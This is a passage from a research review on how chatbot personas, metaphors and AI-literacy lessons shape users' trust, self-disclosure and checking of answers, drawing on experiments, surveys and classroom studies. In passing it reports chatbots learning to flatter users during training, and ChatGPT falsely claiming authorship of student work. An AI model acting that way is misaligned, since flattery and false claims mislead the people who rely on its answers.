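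Each percentage in the table is based on only 11 to 21 answers. The figures for the authority imply that workers followed 1 of 11 wrong answers in the clear cases and 1 of 14 in the ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous cases, the paper repeats the regression results from the clear ones instead of reporting a separate test. But the published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences from the neutral chatbot in the ambiguous cases (p ≈ .01 for the authority and p ≈ .002 for the friend).

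### Why the official voice helped

In interviews, workers described the friend's advice as confirmation from a colleague. One, asked about a routine task, said "it was just a quick yes". The official style felt out of place in a chat, so people stopped to compare the advice with what they knew. Another worker, who spotted the mistake this way, said, "I slowed down and compared." This explanation relies on workers' memories of their own thinking, not on measured response times.

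Workers who were unsure of the answer treated a colleague's story as evidence. One was wrongly told that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice, she assumed it was an update she hadn't been trained on. With the official voice, workers instead thought back to their training, even when they thought it was hard to apply in a village.

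Another possible explanation has less to do with tone. Changing the source also changes the claim, although Wadhwa and colleagues describe the content as identical across roles. In the incorrect advice about the reluctant family, the authority said that official guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist, which a trained worker can recognise as false. The friend said that a colleague had stopped trying to persuade a family, which could easily be true. The chatbot that reported what colleagues do claimed that 81% of them accept the family's decision. A worker who believed that figure would have a reason to do the same.

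The researchers partly accept this point, noting that trusting colleagues usually serves ASHAs well because colleagues know what is feasible locally. ASHAs can come to trust a chatbot in the same way, even though it isn't answerable to anyone in the village.

Chance may also have helped the authority. The researchers drew the questions at random from two sets of five and did not balance them perfectly across the roles, so the authority may have received some of the easier errors.

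It would be risky to conclude that every health chatbot should sound official. ASHAs have studied the guidelines and could compare the advice with them, but a patient without that training might take an official tone as a reason to stop checking. A live chatbot that attributed its mistakes to the health department would also spread false information about official policy.

The authority role worked best but was the least popular. When workers compared two chatbots side by side, they preferred the friend in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the authority in 11. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using the friend while people explore a topic and the authority when they are about to act, or combining a colleague's story with the guideline, but they haven't tested either idea.

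### What people tell a chatbot friend

The workers had good reasons to like the friend. Some said they could ask it about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged, and one recalled a supervisor who had scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for a typing mistake. A friendly role may therefore encourage people to ask questions they would otherwise keep to themselves, but also to share information they would be wiser to keep private.

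Psychologists have long held that relationships deepen as people tell each other more, and more personal, things. *Tailored to you* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots and suggests that an agreeable, validating chatbot can get people to open up, as a good listener does. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people disclosed more after a chatbot had "disclosed" something about itself. The benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate.

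But people are sometimes more comfortable with a chatbot that acts like a stranger. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment comparing a chatbot that presented itself as a companion who remembered past conversations with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. People had two conversations on different days, one about feelings and one about facts. When the conversation about feelings came first, people talking to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing things, because they valued the anonymity and expected less judgement. When the factual conversation came first, that difference disappeared, and people talking to the companion enjoyed themselves more. A chatbot that claims to be a friend from the start may seem intrusive.

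A friendly role can also make people forget who else receives what they share. In *Metaphors as Scaffolds*, Kim and Hiniker (2026) reexamined interviews in which 23 people aged 15 to 24 imagined a social network at Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. The participants pictured Dobby, a loyal house-elf, as their personal assistant, and many trusted him within minutes. One would have given him access to everything, and another would have confided "problems that I couldn't discuss with anyone" in the real world.

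As soon as the interviewer mentioned a "House Elf Association" that collected data, the participant who had offered full access wanted to keep some old memories private. Kim and Hiniker conclude that the image of a companion had led people to apply the norms of friendship, such as loyalty and confidentiality, to an exchange that was really with an institution. They see the same danger in commercial products such as Replika and Character.ai. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) also warns that a chatbot that feels like an empathetic friend may lower people's inhibitions while a company controls the information they share.

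This is an interpretation of interviews that had another purpose. The participants didn't disclose anything to a real product, and no comparison group considered a less lovable assistant. Dobby's reputation for loyalty may have mattered more than the role of companion. Still, the change after the association came up suggests a practical remedy of reminding people who receives their data just before they share it.

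The information users share with chatbots can be very sensitive. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat histories donated by users of companion chatbots. Conversations with little self-disclosure covered subjects such as daily routines or philosophy, while those with a lot of it included personal distress and suicidal thoughts.

There is less evidence on whether giving a chatbot the role of friend makes people depend on it. Kadambi and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of Americans reported emotionally intimate or romantic relationships with AI, and many described distress when its behaviour changed. They also cite a long-term study in which people who saw a chatbot as more human reported greater changes in how they related to other people. Neither result shows that the role caused the attachment, because people who want company may both choose a chatbot friend and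 see it as human.

A bond with a chatbot can also help people give up a false belief. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a social chatbot gave wrong information, and a web page, the same chatbot or an expert chatbot then corrected it. People who felt a stronger connection with the social chatbot changed their beliefs more, but only when that chatbot corrected its own mistake. The same bond might make a new mistake more convincing, and a chatbot can correct only the errors that it or its developers detect.

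## When users check a chatbot's answers

People who are unsure of a chatbot's answer can open a source it cites, search for the claim elsewhere, ask a follow-up question, or look for contradictions in the reply. A metaphor could affect any of these checks. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine might compare several pages before believing an answer, or might assume that the chatbot has already looked it up.

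### Measuring checks

| Kind of check | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited source | Clicks on links, or hovering over them | Whether the person read the page and found the claim there |
| Searching elsewhere | Web addresses that a browser extension records, or people's own reports | What the person was looking for |
| Asking the same chatbot again | Messages sent, or a follow-up question the person would like to ask | Whether the new reply contains new evidence |
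| Noticing a contradiction | Agreement with contradictory replies compared with consistent ones | Whether the person then found out which statement was true |

Users may click on a citation without doubting the answer. Users of an AI tool for scientific research clicked on citations slightly more often in reports that a language model had rated as high quality, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). Some were probably following up an interesting reference.

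Asking the same chatbot again is usually a weak check, because it still has the same gaps in its knowledge and its first answer is already in the conversation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

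Users kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they corrected a wrong answer, but at least ten of the original answers were wrong, so most of the mistakes went uncorrected. Users' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

A follow-up question is more useful if it adds new evidence or breaks the problem into parts. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT gave two different years for the car, so the participant asked about each fact separately and reached the right answer.

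### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, in August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions along with replies from Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Chen and colleagues later reused this task. Each reply included an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

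| Reply included | Agreed when Theta was right (H) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (F) | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

(The d' values follow from the two percentages.)

Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but the improvement was modest. With sources alone, people answered about 53% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% they would have got by always agreeing with the chatbot. The questions were hard partly because the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

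Sources alone worked best here only because Theta was wrong so often. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had kept the same habits, they would have answered about 74% of the questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

Participants clicked on at least one source in 26% of the cases where Theta provided them. Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time.

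When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. These percentages imply a d' (a measure of how well people told Theta's right answers from its wrong ones) of about 0.57 for people who opened a source and roughly zero for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They still got 63% of the questions wrong when Theta was wrong, so opening an accurate page doesn't guarantee that people will find the mistake.

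Links also seem to reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Several participants wrote that simply having sources made an answer more credible.

Kim and colleagues also looked at contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory wrong replies and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. None of Theta's right replies contained a contradiction, so doubting contradictory replies could only help people avoid errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment,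 half the contradictory replies were right, so the greater suspicion that followed the machine video could also lead people to reject right answers.

### Chatbots compared with web search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring 2023 experiment in which 90 Americans were asked to choose vehicles for a delivery business. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the others used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that answered from memory without links.

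People using GPT-3.5 took about 1.6 minutes per pair of vehicles, compared with 3.4 for people using the search engine. On the first four pairs, they did about as well (95% and 92% correct, a difference that could be due to chance). The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get one vehicle's cargo space wrong. On that pair, 47% of the GPT-3.5 users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users. The two groups still rated their results about equally reliable.

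Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 30 asked only one question about the last pair, and 23 of those accepted a wrong answer. Eleven people asked four or more questions, received accurate replies and chose correctly, probably because they asked for each measurement separately. Nobody who received a wrong answer reworded the question.

This experiment compared two systems, and both have changed a great deal since. It didn't test a metaphor. The model's instructions began "You are a search engine", but participants never saw them.

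A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested whether highlighting could help. Some participants saw numbers in red if the model had rated their probability at 50% or less, and others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult pair, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Accuracy stayed high on the easy pairs, so there was no sign that the colours made people reject right answers.

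Two features of the design made highlighting look especially useful. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a task where the model's wrong answers were likely to have low confidence, whereas a chatbot can also give wrong answers with high confidence. They also supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair. Anyone who saw the red highlighting and asked again therefore got better information, which a user of an ordinary chatbot can't count on. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers.

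Using a chatbot instead of a search engine doesn't always leave people worse informed, since checking less does little harm when the answers are right. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report that chatbots increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself (*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises research by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but did no worse at choosing the best option.

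### How often people open sources

The best data on everyday behaviour come from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

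In one study, search users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of query and for individual habits, but the data can't show that the summaries caused them. The lower click rate also doesn't measure a decline in checking, because people often click on a result to find an answer rather than to check one.

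The 1% figure is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the search pages in April, so some people may have seen different summaries or none. Many of the searches were probably too trivial for the summaries to be worth checking.

Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy often ignore its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

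People sound more diligent when they describe their own habits. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked its answers, 14 said they always did, and the rest said they sometimes did. They most often checked by looking for more information online or reviewing the sources the AI provided. This is consistent with the browsing data, because someone who reads 100 AI summaries and opens one source can truthfully claim to check sometimes.

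People also differ widely from the average. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded the websites they visited. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. These participants checked far more than Google's users did, but they had a search button beside each question, a small payment for each right answer and a tracker in their browser.

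When users did visit ordinary websites, only 1% of the pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links. Users may therefore check answers by searching elsewhere more often than clicks on citations suggest.

### What the search engine metaphor carries over

The idea that a chatbot looks things up is much more accurate than it was in 2023. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, when it searches the web, rewrites the user's question, retrieves candidate pages and selects some to cite. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web for 98.6% of the prompts in a set of 587, though it might search less often for other kinds of questions.

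A search doesn't guarantee a source or a right answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 cited nothing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but was third in accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 was second in citation frequency and fifth in accuracy (85.0%). Six models are too few to rule out a link between citation frequency and accuracy, but users can't treat a citation as proof that an answer is accurate.

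Many people think chatbots look up answers, whether or not they would call one a search engine. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. When asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses.

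*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes a common belief among interviewees that "ChatGPT is a super searcher". People who held it imagined the chatbot searching the internet or a database for keywords and then combining the results. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some interviewees similarly assumed that chat answers summarised the pages in the search results, while others had no idea where the answers came from.

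This belief could encourage people to look for the original pages or make looking seem unnecessary. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed leaned towards thinking it unnecessary. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another took a label of high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". These remarks and the rise in confidence when Theta provided sources suggest that users can carry over the expectation that an answer has been looked up without the habit of comparing sources.

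Users may also have less of a habit of checking sources to carry over to chatbots than the metaphor implies. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India. Almost none could explain how to judge a source's credibility, beyond a vague sense that some outlets have a political slant.

Comparing web pages doesn't always help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who visited fewer. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a web search could easily turn up the same mistake.

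No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a metaphor changes how often people check sources. Spatharioti and colleagues compared search systems, Kim and colleagues varied what a reply contained, and the Pew researchers observed people using Google. None of them gave people different metaphors for the same chatbot and counted the sources they opened. The interviews and polls show what people believe about chatbots, but not whether those beliefs affect how much they check.

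In the nearest test, Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and praised their questions. The warm style had no significant effect on checking, but the estimates were so uncertain that the experiment could have missed a large change in either direction. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with wrong answers (p = .030). The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant (p = .057), so the warm style seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, without making them better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

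## Lessons built on metaphors

Teachers already use metaphors to encourage people to check what chatbots tell them. They can do more with a metaphor than is possible in a label or a headline, because they have time to explain which parts of it are accurate and which aren't. But researchers have tested few of these lessons, and mostly by asking students what they know or how they feel about AI.

### From a familiar thing to a rule for use

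*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen when someone takes a comparison for granted. In May 2023, a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT wrongly replied that it had. The teacher failed the students, and several could not graduate. The teacher had apparently assumed that ChatGPT, like a person, would remember what it had written.

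A good lesson covers the differences between the two things a metaphor compares as well as the similarities. Gupta and colleagues borrow an example from Lukeš (2019), in which students picture electric current as flowing water. The metaphor makes the subject less daunting, but some students then wonder how the water gets into the wires. Lukeš suggests comparing the two things point by point, adding a second metaphor for whatever the first leaves out, and eventually having students invent their own.

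Students learning about chatbots also need a rule for using them, since they must decide what to do with the answers. Their teacher has to choose a familiar thing to compare the model to, match the parts of the two, work out a rule and explain where the comparison fails.

Predictive text on a phone is a popular metaphor in lessons about chatbots. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West ask readers to supply the last word of a sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and are returning home. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West explain that an LLM is vastly more powerful than a phone's keyboard but works on a similar principle.

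| On the phone | In the model | What a user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| After "Hey can you", the keyboard suggests "please", "send" or "give" | The model computes how likely each next word is | Common phrases and well-known facts will usually come out right |
| A suggested name can fit the sentence but be the wrong person's | An invented citation can have a perfectly normal form | Smooth wording is no evidence that a detail is right |
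| The user accepts or ignores each word | The chatbot picks the words itself and carries on | Nobody has reviewed the answer before the user reads it |

"Barn" is easy to predict in a sentence about cows because people often write about the two together. The words "The trial was published in" suggest that a journal's name comes next, but hundreds of journals would be plausible and only one is right. Many names and dates are also hard to predict from context, so the rule is to check names, dates and citations first. The "confabulation" metaphor leads to similar advice.

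The comparison fails for chatbots that search the web or run code. A chatbot that searches can copy a date from a page instead of predicting it from memory, and one that runs code can calculate a total instead of guessing it. In those cases, the user should check the cited page or the program's data and formula. The rule also won't catch an answer that gets every name right but applies the law of the wrong country.

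Bergstrom and West themselves point out another difference: chatbots, unlike phone keyboards, learn to flatter during training. But they also warn readers not to be lured into thinking that LLMs can reason logically. This warning doesn't follow from the metaphor, and AI's recent mathematical proofs have made it out of date. A student who believed it might reject good answers in mathematics and programming.

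### Guessing shapes and taking turns

In *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, Chen and Pu (2026) propose two games based on the comparison. In *Learn Like an LLM*, players see 10 to 12 coloured shapes and get ten tries to guess which sequences belong to a hidden set. They score a point for each shape that can follow the one before it, and three more if the whole sequence is in the set.

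Players learn only afterwards that each shape stood for an English word and that the hidden sequences were sentences. By then they may know which shapes go together without knowing what any of them means, much as a model picks up patterns among words. Chen and Pu leave players to discuss whether a model that has learned these patterns also knows what the words mean. The hidden set leaves out some grammatical sentences, so players also learn how much a model depends on the particular text it was trained on.

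In *Tag-Team Text Generation*, the player and the computer write an answer together. The computer offers five words with their probabilities, and the player picks one. Then the player offers three words and the computer picks one at random, which may spoil the player's plan. Chen and Pu want players to conclude that LLMs don't "think ahead". That lesson is doubtful for current chatbots, many of which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

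Chen and Pu acknowledge that the games differ from real models. For example, a real model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, not just five. They also worry that people could enjoy the games without connecting them to LLMs. They have not yet tested either game, and neither includes a rule for using chatbots, so a player could learn that chance affects a chatbot's wording and still not know which parts of an answer to check.

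### An oracle or a bullshit machine

Bergstrom and West's online course includes many rules for using LLMs. Its 18 lessons, each five to ten minutes long, are for first-year university students and high-school pupils. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines*, Bergstrom and West call it a humanities course about when to use LLMs, why, and above all why not. After early lessons on autocomplete and bullshit, it covers subjects such as search, writing, education, science and democracy.

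The two metaphors in the course's title raise the question of how a machine with no regard for truth can seem so much like an oracle. Bergstrom and West answer in *The Nature of Bullshit* that LLMs are superhumanly good at sounding convincing. They reject the word "hallucination" partly because it implies a malfunction, and they think a model that invents a source is working as designed. Chatbots that often decline to answer, such as Gemini 4 Argon, don't fit that description well.

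The course's best advice depends less on either metaphor. In *Poisonous Mushrooms and Doggie Passports*, Bergstrom and West sort questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how easily the user could check it. They advise against asking a chatbot whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, because a wrong answer could do serious harm and would be hard to check. A chatbot is more suitable for finding out whether a dog needs papers to travel from the United States to Canada, provided the user asks for links to official sources. When they tried this, ChatGPT led them to the right page on a Canadian government site.

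They also recommend chatbots for rephrasing an awkward sentence, which users can judge by reading it, and for writing code that users can understand and test. People can use chatbots for ideas to try, but shouldn't treat the output as instructions. This rule will stay useful longer than a general warning about bullshit, because it still makes sense if chatbots become much more accurate.

People can misjudge a chatbot's answer when they only read it over. Bergstrom and West asked ChatGPT whether the term for true randomness is "aleatory" or "aleatoric" uncertainty, and they report its answer, "aleatory", as correct. But both terms are in use, and machine-learning researchers usually write "aleatoric".

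The instructor's guide adds classroom exercises. After seeing a quotation that ChatGPT invented and attributed to Noam Chomsky, students trace quotations to their source. They ask the same question several times and in different words to see whether the answer changes. They practise "lateral reading", which means judging a web page by finding out who wrote, published and paid for it. They also discuss rival metaphors, including the parrot, the blurry JPEG and Sam Altman's "calculator for words".

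Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the course changes students' reliance on chatbots. Even an evaluation that found an improvement would not show whether the metaphors or the exercises caused it.

### What students learned in class

One small classroom experiment suggests that a lesson's exercises may matter more than its metaphor. In *Fact checking ChatGPT*, Hicks (2023) asked a critical thinking class to read Ted Chiang's essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. The students then had ChatGPT write short papers with bibliographies and spent about 40 minutes searching for the references. They found that 38% didn't exist and another 20% had errors in details such as the authors' names.

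Afterwards, many students wrote that they no longer trusted ChatGPT as a source of information. The metaphor probably had little effect on this, since few had understood the essay and Hicks ended up explaining it after the exercise. Some concluded that the references that did exist were reliable, while others realised they would have to read a paper to know whether it supported ChatGPT's claim. Hicks collected these comments informally and didn't test whether the students got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

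Hicks also recommends a metaphor from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who compare an LLM to an improvising actor. A chatbot can produce the kind of citation an expert would use, just as an actor can play a starship engineer convincingly without knowing any engineering. The comparison gives students a reason to look up the citation even when the answer sounds expert.

Lessons about how models work don't have to reduce enthusiasm, as the short machine video described earlier left viewers more positive about LLMs. Such lessons may still improve how people explain errors. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 first-year computing students in Finland train a real language model small enough to run in a web browser. The students chose the training text and watched the output change within minutes from random characters to readable prose.

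Before and after the exercise, students explained why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. These included the idea that a model had searched the web badly or mistranslated its answer from English into Finnish. But the study had no comparison group, and its statistical test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people.

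The students may also have overgeneralized from a small example. They often attributed errors to too little training data or too short a training period. That explains why a tiny model produces gibberish, but it poorly explains why a commercial chatbot invents a fluent citation. Blaming a bad web search is no longer a misconception, because many chatbots do search and can pick the wrong page. Pope and Tedre measured knowledge, and didn't ask about trust or give students any answers to accept or reject.

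Other researchers have collected learners' metaphors without testing their effects. For a Turkish master's thesis, *Fen bilgisi öğretmen adaylarının yapay zeka hakkındaki algıları ve bilişsel yapıları*, Aşçı (2025) had 30 trainee science teachers make classroom materials with AI tools. Afterwards they associated a wider variety of words with AI, but this doesn't show that their ideas were more accurate. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a survey of 332 pupils, the most common comparisons for generative AI were sources of knowledge such as encyclopedias (18.4%) and humans or brains (17.8%). The pupils took the survey once, not before and after a lesson. Neither study measured how participants judged right and wrong answers from AI.

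There are also suggested lessons in which students examine or invent metaphors. *Funhouse Mirror or Echo Chamber* (Roe, Furze and Perkins, 2024) proposes combining conceptual metaphor theory with UNESCO's list of the AI skills students need. Times Higher Education describes a class in which teams had 25 minutes to design a metaphor before the other students voted on it. One team chose Linguini, the chef in *Ratatouille* who cooks under the direction of a rat hidden in his hat. Gupta and colleagues tested seven questions about each metaphor on themselves, so their results are their own reflections, not evidence about students.

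### Acting out the training of a model

Only one of these lessons, LLMimic, has had a randomised test that also measured decisions. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as an online tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the learner plays a language model. Players first choose likely next words, then imitate examples of good answers, and finally pick the better of two acceptable replies. Wrong choices raise an error score on the screen. One weakness of comparing the player to a model is that players understand the sentences they complete, whereas Chen and Pu's shapes mean nothing to players at first.

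In December 2025, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Participants then rated their own AI literacy on ten items, each from 1 to 7. Total scores averaged 55.2 after LLMimic and 51.4 after the video, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. These scores reflect how well people think they understand AI, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

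Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 in the LLMimic group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the video group. The falls were 0.43 and 0.37 points, so acting out the training can account for only about 0.06 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. Thinking about AI for a while, or answering the same question twice, might also have lowered the ratings.

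Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots built on an OpenAI model. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and marked some as "Featured". People who had used LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half the video group had been persuaded, that would mean about 37% of the LLMimic group. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower odds (p = .045). Participants also knew they wouldn't have to pay anything, though the researchers asked them to act as if the money were real.

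The chatbots' requests weren't right or wrong like factual answers, so the experiment can't show whether LLMimic helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The chatbots were less persuasive in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a children's charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, which could also lead them to reject good advice.

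They do see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, the LLMimic group promised more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused. If LLMimic mainly deterred people who would have given small sums to the charity, the average donation would rise without anyone becoming more generous.

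It is also unclear which part of the tutorial made people harder to persuade. Those with higher literacy scores or less trust in AI were no better at resisting. Besides teaching how models learn, LLMimic included examples of manipulation, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how chatbots appeal to emotion. A plain lesson on those tactics might have worked just as well without asking players to act as a language model.

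## Explanations, practice and warnings without a central metaphor

Several experiments have tested plain explanations, practice and warnings that don't seem to rely on a central metaphor, although one warning describes chatbots in distinctly human terms. A lesson built on a metaphor, such as LLMimic, should have to produce better results than these.

### A four-minute text and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. All read a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read how it predicts the next word, how to write prompts, what mistakes it makes and how to check its answers. They spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other 17.

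The researchers explained prediction by asking readers which words could complete "The dog is ___". This is a small example of the model's task, not a metaphor for it. The text ends by calling ChatGPT a tool, but the introduction that both groups read also uses that word, so it can't explain any difference between the groups.

The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils either used ChatGPT's answer or chose from four others.

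| Group | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Discrimination (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

(The last two columns follow from the group averages.)

Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was about 7 percentage points lower among pupils who read the full lesson, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group (p = .025). The lesson therefore made pupils more reluctant to accept answers in general. Pupils who read it were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the sample is too small to show that the lesson caused this. They made 4.6 appropriate decisions out of eight, and the others made 5.0.

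General suspicion of ChatGPT could reasonably explain the results. The lesson warned pupils that ChatGPT can fail at even simple mathematical and logical problems. All eight puzzles were of that kind, so the warning gave pupils as much reason to doubt the right solutions as the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because suspicious pupils would also have accepted fewer wrong answers. But the pupils did accept slightly fewer, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

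The format may also have made pupils look more suspicious than they were. The lesson recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, which pupils couldn't do with a screenshot. Pupils who wanted to solve the puzzle first had to decline ChatGPT's answer, and the researchers had removed that answer from the options that followed, so a pupil who then worked out that it was right couldn't select it. Some of the extra rejections may have been attempts to check ChatGPT's answer.

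Spending more time didn't clearly help either. Pupils who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). When pupils did reject a wrong solution, they found the right answer only 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as expected when people get better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Earlier studies of this kind mostly used simulated AI systems rather than chatbots, so their results might not apply to chatbots.

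### A two-hour workshop with practice

Younger pupils did better after a longer lesson in which they worked with a chatbot themselves. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French school, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they fail, apparently without a central metaphor. Pupils discussed faulty answers together. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

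Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed. The other half left out something important, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete replies. The pupils didn't know about this difference.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
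| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

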